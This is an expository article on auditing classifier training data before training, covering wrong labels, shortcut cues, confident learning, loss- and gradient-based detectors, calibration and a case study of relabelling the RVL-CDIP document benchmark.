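# Auditing Training Data with Interpretable Features: Finding Wrong Labels and Shortcuts Before Training

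## Wrong labels, shortcuts and what can be checked before training

In a dataset for telling AI-written text from human-written text, the AI-written examples end in a full stop far more often than the human ones. A classifier trained on this dataset can get much of its accuracy from the last character of each text, and then fail on texts from other sources.

A classifier's training set is a list of labelled examples, and auditing it means looking for defects before a model learns from them. Label corruption means that some labels differ from what the labelling rule should give, through either random slips or a consistent mistake. A shortcut, often called a spurious correlation in the literature, is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't part of the task, like the full stop above. Black-box error analysis looks for both problems using only a model's predictions, losses and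 errors. Another approach is to describe each example by features a person can read, find which ones predict the label, and have a person judge whether they should.

### Slips, consistent mistakes and disagreement

The mildest form of label corruption is the slip, where an annotator misclicks or loses concentration and the label flips for reasons unrelated to the example. The usual mathematical model for a two-class task gives every label the same chance η of flipping. A classifier with true error rate r disagrees with a noisy label when the classifier is wrong and the label is intact, or when the classifier is right and the label has flipped. The probability of disagreement is therefore r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = η + (1 − 2η)r. With η at 10%, a true error rate of 5% appears as 14%, and one of 20% appears as 26%. The better classifier still looks better as long as η is below one half. *Fundamentals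 for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that random flips leave the expected ranking of classifiers intact, and that their main effect is to increase the number of examples a learner needs.

Experimenters like random label flips because they can create them themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) flipped up to half of the training labels to test classifiers under label noise. A method that handles random flips may still fail on errors that follow a pattern, and such errors are easy to find in real data. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) sorts label noise by whether the chance of an error is the same for every example, depends only on the true class, or also depends on the individual example. The last type occurs, for instance, when some examples are hard for people to classify.

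ImageNet-1k, the image collection on which a generation of vision models trained, has many patterned wrong labels. Its builders scraped images from the web under a provisional label, then asked online workers only whether the named object was present, without offering an alternative. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, describe the effect on the class "tiger cat", which the dictionary behind ImageNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. Many of its training and validation images show tigers, although "tiger" is a separate class. A separately trained image–text model assigned 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training images to "tiger", which the researchers take as a fair estimate of the share of tigers. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, found that 12.3% of ImageNet's wildlife images were wrongly labelled overall, compared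 with 98% of those in the class "black-footed ferret", a rare nocturnal animal that few annotators would recognise.

A classifier trained on such labels learns the mistake, and a validation set with the same mistake then counts its wrong answers as correct. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same Prague group, gives indirect evidence of this. Annotators relabeled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, and the researchers scored thirteen models on the old and new labels. The scores of three classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels changed by between −0.1 and +1.3 percentage points, while five general-purpose models that take both images and text gained between 6.0 and 10.8 points. Part of that gap has other causes, since the new scoring accepts any of several labels for a crowded image and the best ImageNet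 classifier was already at 90%, which left it less room to improve. The comparison is cleaner on the 1,894 images that have only one correct label, different from the original. On these, the best ImageNet classifier got 27% right and InternVL3.5, one of the general-purpose models, got 39%, even though it trailed by more than 17 points on the full set.

Some labels look wrong only because somebody else would have chosen differently. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation errors, where the annotator had an invalid reason such as a misread instruction, from legitimate variation, where competent people interpret an ambiguous item or weigh its merits differently. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, in which people pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure annotation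 error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If the labelling rule does not settle an item, neither answer is an error, and an auditor who changes the minority label is only imposing a personal preference.

The boundary between wrong labels and shortcuts is less firm than the definitions suggest, because a vague labelling rule also produces consistent disagreement. Research groups that set out to correct ImageNet ran into this problem. About 57% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one group, but according to Kisel and colleagues, the groups' labels fully agreed on only 33% of the validation set. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that language models used as annotators favour options that are longer or come earlier in a list. An annotator that favours longer options gets some labels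 wrong and also creates a shortcut, because length then predicts the label across the whole dataset.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives a definition of spurious correlation that a computer can check. An attribute A is spuriously correlated with a label Y when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), that is, when knowing the attribute changes the frequency of the label. But every legitimate feature also meets this definition. In a set of film reviews, for example, words of praise are a legitimate feature, and they change the frequency of the label "positive". A spurious cue must also be irrelevant to the task, and someone who knows the task has to judge that.

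The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds to show that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. This background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by appearance, but it is relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case plumage is spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as ducks on ponds, from those created by the collection process, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. More careful collection can remove the signature, but to break the correlation between ducks and ponds, the curator has to deliberately select images that don't reflect how often the two occur together in nature.

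In that survey, a cue counts as a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it, which leaves no word for a cue in data on which nobody has trained a model yet. A wider sense is more useful for auditing, in which a shortcut is the cue in the dataset and reliance is a model's prediction changing when somebody changes the cue. A model may not rely on every shortcut in its training data. MNLI, for example, is a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high in pairs with the word "never" as in pairs without it. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this odds ratio alone does not show whether a trained model uses the word. When they trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, BERT relied on several surface cues for contradiction that RoBERTa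 did not rely on.

A person can identify a wrong label by reading a single example and comparing it with the labelling rule. A shortcut can't be found this way because it depends on proportions across the dataset. For example, AI-written texts may end in a full stop more often than human-written ones. Each text can look fine on its own, and deleting any one of them would not remove the shortcut.

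### The full stop in numbers

Suppose, to put invented numbers on the opening case, that the dataset holds 500 AI-written and 500 human texts.

| | Ends in a full stop | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Human | 200 | 300 | 500 |

Half of all the texts are AI-written, but the share is 69% among the 650 that end in a full stop, so the cue meets the formal definition above. Its odds ratio is 13.5, far higher than that of "never" in MNLI. A rule that labels texts as AI-written if they end in a full stop, and as human-written otherwise, correctly classifies 450 AI texts and 300 human texts. That is 75% of the 1,000 texts, compared with 50% for random guessing.

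The rule also scores 75%, within sampling error, on another 1,000 texts from the same source, because the cue appears there in the same proportions. Accuracy on held-out data, the usual check on a classifier, therefore does not reveal the shortcut. The rule's accuracy falls to 50% on a website whose editor ends 90% of texts of each kind with a full stop.

Unlike shortcuts, wrong labels raise a classifier's measured error rate. Suppose 20 of the human texts are labelled "AI-written" by mistake, and a classifier has learned to tell the two kinds of text apart perfectly. Measured against the labels, its error rate is 2%, and its errors are exactly the 20 mislabelled texts, so anyone who reads through the errors will find them. The full stop, by contrast, lowers the error rate from 50% to 25% for a rule that uses nothing else. That rule errs on the 50 AI texts without a full stop and the 200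 human texts with one, but all 250 are correctly labelled. An auditor who checked them for wrong labels would find none, and might even change some correct labels to wrong ones.

This contrast usually holds, but there are two exceptions. The first is that a large enough classifier can memorise its training set, including the slips, and then show no error on them. For this reason, methods such as confident learning, which uses predicted probabilities to estimate which labels are wrong, rely on predictions for examples that the model did not see in training. The second exception is the consistent mistake. Suppose the labelling rule counts machine translations as AI-written, but the annotators labelled all of them "human" in both the training data and the held-out data. A classifier that learns the annotators' habit makes no errors on the translations when scored against these labels, so counting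 errors does not reveal the wrong labels, just as it does not reveal the full stop. The tigers among the tiger cats are an example of this kind of mistake.

### What "before training" means

"Before training" means before training the model that somebody intends to deploy. Other models may well have processed the data by then, and audits differ in how much of this processing they need.

The audits that take the least work need no classifier. An auditor lists readable properties of the examples, such as word counts, text length or the columns of a table, and tests each one against the label. The first stages of Ravuru and Srivastava's method work this way. A language model reads batches of texts with the labels hidden, proposes surface patterns, and writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The code then runs over the labelled examples. The method keeps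 a pattern if a statistical test links it to a label in one part of the data and the link also holds in another part. Such a procedure would detect the full stop immediately if the language model proposed it as a pattern.

A second family of audits trains a small classifier on the activations of an existing model. Activations are the long vectors of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. An auditor can run the dataset through any trained network, without changing its weights, and store the activations. This network is called the reader model, and it need not resemble the model that will eventually train on the data. The classifier is called a probe, and it is usually a logistic regression trained to predict the label from the stored activations. In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, as the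 reader. They stored its activations at the last token of each text (a token is a word or part of one) and trained each probe on at most 1,024 examples. Training such a probe takes far less compute than training a language model.

A dense probe uses every dimension of the raw activations, but the individual dimensions have no readable meaning. An auditor can therefore learn from the fitted probe how well the activations predict the label but, without further work, very little about the cue behind the prediction. In the example, the probe might separate the two classes well without the auditor learning about the full stop. An interpretable feature is any dimension that a person can read, such as a word count, a table column, a named visual concept, or one entry in the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a few active entries out of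 thousands, many of which match a recognisable concept. In a probe on interpretable features, each weight belongs to a named feature, and an auditor can act on a name like "fires on a final full stop". Kantamneni and colleagues found a real version of the full-stop problem this way in a public set of human and ChatGPT texts.

Probes are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the full stop example, 90% of AI texts and 40% of human texts end in a full stop. If we draw one text of each kind at random, only the AI text ends in a full stop 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), and the two texts tie 42% of the time. The AUC is therefore 0.54 + 0.21, or 0.75. This equals the accuracy only because the classes are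 the same size. With 50 AI texts and 950 human ones, a rule that always answers "human" is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5, which better reflects its inability to tell the two apart.

The remaining audits examine a classifier that has already been trained on the suspect data. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, look for cases where a medical image classifier relies on traces of an attribute such as the patient's sex. They compare which image regions matter to three trained models: the suspect classifier, one trained on data balanced by sex, and one that predicts sex from the image. This counts as a check before training only if the suspect classifier is a small stand-in for a larger one, or if the findings are used to revise the data before the next run. The method gives evidence about whether the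 classifier relies on a cue, which neither counting nor a probe on a reader model can provide. That evidence applies only to the audited model, though, and the next model may treat the same cue differently, as happened with BERT and RoBERTa.

### Asthma and source tags

The idea of reading features to find faults in data is older than deep learning. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method learned rules that people could read, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

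The pattern was real in the data because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The correlation misleads because it holds only while doctors keep treating asthmatics as urgent cases, even though the labels are correct and asthma is relevant to pneumonia. The team reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to fix it. They held the networks back because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had also learned, and used logistic regression instead, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

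Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 readable features. They fitted a model that adds up one curve per feature plus a few curves for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above every method they compared it with. The asthma pattern showed up again, this time as a graph that an expert could delete or redraw. Other patterns looked like the same problem, such as a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. An odd flat stretch in the heart rate curve led them to discover that the dataset contained no heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever entered the data had coded every normal value as zero.

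Images have no columns to plot, and the best-known shortcut in image data was found by examining trained classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers with excellent test accuracy, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The researchers computed heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision. For pictures of horses, the heatmaps of the older type of classifier highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Removing the tag considerably weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a deep network, hardly reacted to the tag, but it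 recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edge of the picture.

The images had been downloaded automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts that neither the organisers of the PASCAL challenge nor its participants noticed the source tags for many years. Later audits of trained classifiers have automated more of the search for shortcuts. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions, caption them with audio-language models, and use another language model to identify recurring concepts. They found that one of their classifiers used laughter to predict applause. In these cases, people saw the shortcut only after a classifier had learned it. Finding the asthma pattern did not require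 a classifier, because asthma was already a column in the table and a cross-tabulation against deaths would have shown it. The image data had no such column for source tags because nobody had thought to record one.

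## Auditing from predictions and errors alone

An auditor can train a classifier on the suspect data and apply black-box error analysis to the classifier even when the data has no source tags. Most of these methods are meant to find wrong labels. Similar checks for shortcuts depend much more on what the auditor already suspects.

### Confident learning

Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published confident learning in 2021, and an open-source package, cleanlab, made it the usual baseline for finding wrong labels. It is still hard to beat. In *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026), Ali, Kang and Seneviratne trained a system to weight eight detectors based on each dataset's properties. On average, the system did about as well as confident learning alone.

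The procedure starts with cross-validation. The auditor splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four of them and records its predicted probabilities for the fifth, then repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model trained without it. The following invented probabilities for ten texts illustrate the result.

| Text | Given label | Probability of "AI-written" | Probability of "human" | Likely label |
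|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI-written | 0.95 | 0.05 | AI-written |
| B | AI-written | 0.90 | 0.10 | AI-written |
| C | AI-written | 0.85 | 0.15 | AI-written |
| D | AI-written | 0.60 | 0.40 | none |
| E | AI-written | 0.10 | 0.90 | human |
| F | human | 0.10 | 0.90 | human |
| G | human | 0.20 | 0.80 | human |
| H | human | 0.30 | 0.70 | human |
| I | human | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| J | human | 0.85 | 0.15 | AI-written |

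The last column comes from a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the mean predicted probability of j among the examples that bear the label j:

t_j = (1/n_j) × Σ p_i(j), summed over the n_j examples i with given label j.

The threshold for "AI-written" is the mean of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.10, or 0.68. The threshold for "human" is 0.60. An example's likely label is the class whose threshold its probability reaches, or the most probable such class if there are several. Texts D and I reach neither threshold, so they get no likely label. A simpler rule that flags every disagreement between prediction and label would have flagged text I, because the model gives "AI-written" a probability of 0.55. Confident learning doesn't flag it, because 0.55 is below the model's average for texts with that label. Separate thresholds also help when a model is systematically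 less confident about one class than another.

Next, the auditor counts given labels against likely labels.

| | Likely AI-written | Likely human |
|---|---|---|
| Given AI-written | 3 | 1 |
| Given human | 1 | 3 |

The off-diagonal cells count the suspected errors. Each row covers only four of the five texts with that label, so the auditor multiplies the row's counts by 5/4. The two suspected errors become an estimated 2.5 wrong labels in ten, an error rate of 25%.

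Finally, the auditor ranks examples for review. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) describes two ranking rules. The first selects, within each given label, the examples with the lowest probability for that label. The second selects the examples where the probability of some other class exceeds that of the given label by the largest gap. A stricter setting keeps only the examples that both rules select. In the example, text E ranks first with a gap of 0.80 and text J second with 0.70. With two classes, both rules always give the same order because the probabilities add up to one, but with more classes the orders can differ.

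### Loss and margin during training

An approach that takes less compute is to train one model and rank the examples by their loss, which for a classifier is usually −log p, where p is the probability of the given label. If p is 0.95 the loss is 0.05, and if p is 0.10 it is 2.30. This works early in training, when the network has learned the common patterns but not yet memorised the exceptions.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the signal fades during training. The study used the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes that online workers relabelled. About 40% of the labels in this version are wrong. After two passes through the data, ranking by loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.980. After forty passes, the network reproduced 99% of the wrong labels,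 and the AUC had fallen to 0.757.

An auditor therefore has to know when to stop. Area under the margin (AUM), a method from 2020, avoids this choice. At every pass it subtracts the highest score of any other class from the score of the given label, and it averages the result over the whole training run. A mislabelled example has a low average because similar, correctly labelled examples teach the model to favour a different label. To set a cut-off, the auditor assigns a small share of the examples to a made-up extra class that is certain to be wrong. Pellegrino and colleagues explain that an example counts as suspect if its average falls below the 99th percentile of this group.

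### Calibration

All of these scores rely on the model's probabilities being meaningful. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 belong to the class. Uncalibrated models tend to give rare classes probabilities that are too low, so an auditor who ranks examples by confidence will flag many correctly labelled ones from those classes.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* shows this on a collection of text messages, 90% legitimate and the rest spam. With an uncalibrated model, the five most suspicious messages according to AUM were all labeled "spam", three of them correctly. After calibration, the list began with phone advertisements labeled "legitimate". These errors are more useful to find for a spam filter, since spam is the rarer class.

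The remedy is to calibrate the model with a small function, fitted on examples held back from training, that maps its probabilities to observed frequencies. The researchers tested two such functions with four detectors on 19 datasets of text and tables, whose wrong labels came from simple rules such as "a review with the word *pleasant* is positive". They removed the most suspicious examples, retrained a linear classifier and measured its loss on clean test data. Calibration significantly reduced this loss for all four detectors. A few dozen held-back examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. When the held-back labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training set, the calibrated detectors did no worse than the uncalibrated ones, but not clearly better.

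This measures the quality of the retrained classifier, which is related to the share of wrong labels found but isn't the same thing. A detector that misses many wrong labels can still score well if it leaves rare classes intact.

### Wrong labels that the model has already fitted

Li and colleagues designed their label-swap audit for cases where an auditor has a finished model and its training data but no record of the training run. The audit uses gradients, so it requires access to the network's internals and is not strictly a black-box method. Like the black-box methods, however, it lists suspect examples without giving a readable reason for any of them.

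An example's gradient records, for each weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Within a layer, it combines the layer's input, which depends on the picture, with an error signal, which depends on the label. Once the network has fitted a wrong label, the error signal is tiny, and neither the loss nor the overall size of the gradient looks unusual. The pattern of the gradient across the weights survives. Li and colleagues isolate it by taking absolute values and dividing by their sum:

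q(y) = |g(y)| / ‖g(y)‖₁, where g(y) is the example's gradient under label y.

The audit then averages q over the examples of each class. A cat labelled "dog" combines the inputs of a cat with the error signal of a dog, so its pattern fits neither average well. If the auditor relabels it "cat" and recomputes the gradient, the pattern fits the average for cats. To turn this into a rule, let m(y) be the cosine similarity between q(y) and the average for class y, minus the highest similarity between q(y) and the average of any other class. The audit finds the class a, other than the given label, that the example resembles most, and flags the example if m(a) is greater than m(given label). The rule has no threshold to choose, and a is the proposed correction.

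On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the score behind this rule reached an AUC of 0.965 after forty passes, when the loss had dropped to 0.757. Li and colleagues also compared the audit with confident learning, for which they trained four more models. The table below gives their results for one network on 5,000 examples per dataset. CIFAR-100N resembles CIFAR-10N but has 100 classes. Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes, and the researchers flipped 40% of its labels at random. In Food-101N, the labels are the web searches that returned the pictures. Precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong. The last two columns give the share of wrong labels found, which follows from the other figures.

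| Dataset | Truly wrong | Flagged: confident learning | Flagged: label swap | Precision: confident learning | Precision: label swap | Found: confident learning | Found: label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest | 39.4% | 34.3% | 28.9% | 93% | 97% | 81% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 34.7% | 19.2% | 84% | 96% | 70% | 45% |
| Food-101, random flips | 39.8% | 43.4% | 38.1% | 80% | 95% | 87% | 91% |
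| Food-101N | 19.2% | 19.8% | 13.1% | 46% | 74% | 48% | 50% |

Confident learning found more of the human labeling mistakes in the two CIFAR sets, while the label-swap audit raised fewer false alarms on every dataset. On Food-101N, confident learning flagged 19.8% of the examples, close to the 19.2% that were wrong, but more than half of the labels it flagged were correct, and it missed about as many wrong labels as it found. A good estimate of the error rate is therefore little evidence that a method flags the right examples. Over eleven noisy datasets, the two methods ranked examples about equally well, with mean AUCs of 0.969 for confident learning and 0.958 for the label-swap audit, and the difference was not statistically significant. The label-swap audit was much faster, taking 14 seconds, while the further trainings for confident learning took about 23 minutes on one graphics processor.

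Confident learning did worse when the mistakes were consistent, with 40% of the labels in each affected class moved to one fixed partner class, such as from truck to automobile. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.919 on CIFAR-10 and 0.691 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.992 and 0.935 for the label-swap audit. The label-swap audit was much weaker on text than on images. Its mean AUC over nine combinations of language model and dataset was 0.723, still better than the other scores computed from the finished model, which averaged between 0.53 and 0.58. Li and colleagues did not run confident learning on text.

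*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) also uses the network's internal activations, because the network's predictions had learned to reproduce the wrong labels. The method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's activations just before the output layer, and flags an example when the other class's distribution fits it better. Chaudhry and colleagues observe that confident learning on medical images achieves its precision by leaving many wrong labels undetected, and they report finding markedly more of them without losing precision.

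### Four hundred thousand scanned pages

Most of these experiments use errors that researchers planted or that a second set of labels reveals. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides a harder test, because people reviewed every label in RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for document classification. The dataset has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and résumé, and the best reported accuracy on it is 98.8%. The pages and their labels come from an archive that American tobacco companies had to open as a result of litigation. Nobody had ever published definitions of the categories.

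Larson and Leach therefore had to write the definitions themselves, starting by reading 16,000 pages. Seven volunteer undergraduates then reviewed the whole collection in single-category batches of 1,000 pages, marking whether each page met the definition, did not meet it, or left them unsure. The project lead rechecked every negative or unsure judgement and a sample of the positive ones. The review took about two years. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the annotators' agreement (Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.74.

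They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabelled pages, 5.2% of the collection, fitted none of the 16 categories. Another 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted more than one. Error rates ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The mistakes were also systematic: 84% of the relabelled letters were actually memos, and 87% of the relabelled invoices were budgets.

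On the 40,000 test pages, the review found a wrong or unsure label on 11.8%. Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the same pages with eleven models they had trained on the original labels. Depending on the model, it estimated that 2.0 to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, and it flagged only 10.5 to 22.8% of the wrong or unsure labels. Between 40 and 57% of the flagged pages had such a label. With LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models, confident learning gave its lowest estimate and flagged the smallest share of the wrong or unsure labels. Among letters, 30.7% of the test labels were wrong or unsure, and confident learning found about one in eight of these.

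Confident learning treats a label as suspect when the model confidently predicts a different one, which assumes that the model has learned the correct rule from mostly correct labels. But many of the archive's mistakes were consistent, like the tigers labelled "tiger cat" in ImageNet, so the models learned them too. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the same mistakes appear in every part of the data. On the test pages with a corrected category, LayoutLMv3 predicted the original, wrong label 76% of the time and the corrected one 16% of the time. A simpler classifier based on word counts repeated the wrong label on only 57% of them.

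A shortcut probably made this worse. During the litigation, clerks stamped an identification code on nearly every page, and pages with neighbouring codes tend to share a label. When the researchers erased the codes, the accuracy of their image classifiers fell by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the pages whose labels the review could neither confirm nor correct to a single category, and by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others. The models were apparently using the codes to reproduce labels that the page's content did not support. If so, the shortcut kept confident learning from flagging those labels. Running confident learning on models trained without the codes would test this.

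Two other explanations seem less important, because confident learning found the pages with a corrected category about as rarely as the other wrong or unsure pages. The first is that it can only propose another listed category, which would explain only why it misses pages that fit none. The second is that 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set, from which a model can memorise even a wrong label. But near-copies are more common among the pages with a corrected category (48%) than among the others (21%), so they would probably have made the two rates differ if they mattered much.

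The result depends on the reviewers' definitions. For example, bank cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because they were more common there. Some of the relabelled invoices therefore count as errors only under a rule introduced after the original labelling. A model that has learned the archive's labelling patterns will confidently predict the original label for such a page, and no method based on its predictions could determine which rule the auditor should adopt.

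Confident learning was still better than checking pages at random. The review found 4,719 pages with wrong or unsure labels. Among the 4,719 pages that confident learning ranked lowest, between 34.5 and 40.0% had such a label, about three times the rate in the whole test set. The method is useful for deciding which pages to read first, but its estimate of the error rate was far too low here. In an earlier study, Larson and other colleagues reviewed a sample of 16,000 training pages by hand, and their estimate was also too low, but only by 0.7 to 0.9 points compared with what the full review later found.

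### Language models as second annotators

A model that has never trained on the suspect labels cannot have learned their mistakes, which is the argument for relabelling with a language model. The auditor gives the model the labelling rule and an example without its existing label, and asks it to choose a label or answer that none fits. A person then reads the examples where the model's label differs from the existing one. Kantamneni and colleagues used language models this way on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

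The RVL-CDIP audit allows a rough estimate of how well this works, although Larson and Leach did not run it as a search for errors. They tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model built to choose among listed options, without training it on the dataset. Given only the page image and the category names, Jev matched the original label on 72.1% of test pages and on 79.0% of those with a correct label. These figures imply that it disagreed with about 79% of the wrong or unsure labels, and that about a third of its disagreements fell on such labels. By the same arithmetic, Llama 4 Maverick, a general language model from Meta that read the text of the pages, disagreed with roughly three quarters of the wrong or unsure labels, with a precision of 28%. Flagging every disagreement with a trained model found only 23.5 to 38.4% of these labels across the eleven models, with a precision of 38 to 53%.

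An auditor using Jev would have to read about 11,200 of the 40,000 test pages to find some 3,750 wrong or unsure labels. The prompt probably caused some of the false alarms, because it gave only the category names, and a name like "budget" doesn't show that the category includes cheques. Newer models given the full definitions may well do better.

The method needs a written labelling rule, which RVL-CDIP lacked for a decade. It also replaces the annotators' consistent mistakes with the language model's own. One of these is choosing options too often because they come early in a list, and shuffling the options between examples counters it. If a language model produced the labels, a related model may make the same errors and agree with the wrong labels.

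### Predicting the label from too little

To look for shortcuts, an auditor can train a classifier on a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. Researchers call this a partial-input baseline, and they have applied it since 2018 to sentence pairs like those in MNLI. No one should be able to tell from the second sentence alone whether it follows from the first. If a classifier given only the second sentence does clearly better than always guessing the most common label, the way people wrote those sentences must contain clues to the label.

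Larson and Leach did this with the stamped codes, which appear on 92% of the RVL-CDIP pages they sampled. They described each code by its position, size and format and by the labels of the training pages with the nearest numbers. A classifier given only these descriptions was right on 69.2% of the test pages, while guessing among 16 equally common categories would give about 6%. A classifier given only the names of the image files, which contain the same numbers, was right on 68.8%.

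However, a high score does not establish that a model relies on the cue. When the researchers erased the codes from the test pages, their seven image classifiers lost between 3.1 and 4.8 points, and Donut, a published document model, dropped from 95.2 to 84.2%. When they also trained the image classifiers on pages without codes, accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.0 points below the original. The codes alone could predict 69% of the labels, but the classifiers did almost as well without them because the rest of the page carried most of the same information.

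The auditor has to decide in advance which part of the input to isolate. In this case, Saifullah and colleagues had provided a hint in 2024 by noticing that trained document classifiers often relied on the codes. A low score rules out a shortcut only in the part that the auditor tested. A high score may be harmless if that part legitimately contains some of the answer, as the opening sentence of a film review often does.

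### Counting words against labels

For text, an auditor can test thousands of small cues at once by counting how often each word occurs with each label. If a word occurs in n texts, a share p of them bears a certain label, and that label's share in the whole dataset is p₀, a simple test statistic is

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

For the full stop in the earlier example, z is 9.8, far beyond what chance would produce. Rare words need more caution, because a word that occurs in only eight texts will have the same label in all of them by chance about once in 128 times. Among 10,000 words that each occur in eight texts, an auditor would expect about 78 to do so. The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of words tested. For 10,000 words and a 5% level, this means requiring a z of about 4.6.

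An auditor can also misjudge a shortcut by reading a percentage in the wrong direction. Larson and Leach report that 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with the digit 5, and conclude that this digit is nearly sufficient to identify the category. But 51% of the codes on résumés and 44% of those on letters also begin with 5. Their figures imply that only about 30% of the pages whose code begins with 5 are handwritten. That is still far above the 6% expected by chance, and any other first digit practically rules out the handwritten category.

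An auditor can count words without suspecting any particular one, but must still choose what to count. A program that strips punctuation before counting would miss the full stop. Word counts also cannot reveal cues such as sentence order, and images have no ready-made vocabulary to count.

### Weak subgroups

A classifier's overall accuracy can hide groups of examples on which it fails. The standard check divides held-out data by label and by a suspected cue, then computes the accuracy in each group. For example, the full-stop rule is right on every AI-written text that ends in a full stop and every human text that doesn't, and wrong on all the others. A gap in accuracy like this suggests the classifier relies on the cue.

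Breaking results down by document type can also show that a suspected cue is not a shortcut. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the pages, Jev's accuracy on the page images fell by 0.6 points, although Jev had never trained on the dataset and could not have learned what the codes reveal. The whole loss came from pictures of file folders, where accuracy fell from 79.9% to 69.4%. The code is one of the few printed marks on many folder covers, so erasing it leaves the page nearly blank.

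This check requires a recorded value of the cue for every example and enough examples in each cell. If a cell has 50 examples and the true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

When the auditor has no cue in mind, a program can search for subgroups where the classifier does badly. A simple method labels each held-out example by whether the classifier got it right, then trains a shallow decision tree to predict the failures from the available columns. Each branch of the tree describes a subgroup, such as "short texts from forum B". If there are no columns, the program can cluster the examples by their activations in an existing model, and a person then looks at the clusters with the most errors to work out what the examples in each have in common.

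Such a search finds groups that score low by chance as well as real weaknesses. If 1,000 candidate groups of 50 examples all have a true accuracy of 80%, the worst will typically show about 62%, so the auditor has to confirm each finding on fresh data. The search also can't find a shortcut unless the data contains counterexamples to it. If every AI-written text ended in a full stop and no human text did, the full-stop rule would make no errors, and there would be no weak subgroup to find.

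### Data from another source

Data from a different source may contain counterexamples that the dataset lacks. The auditor labels examples from that source by the same rule and measures how far the classifier's accuracy drops. The auditor does not need a list of suspected cues, but the source must not share those cues, and the labelling rule must be clear enough to apply to new data.

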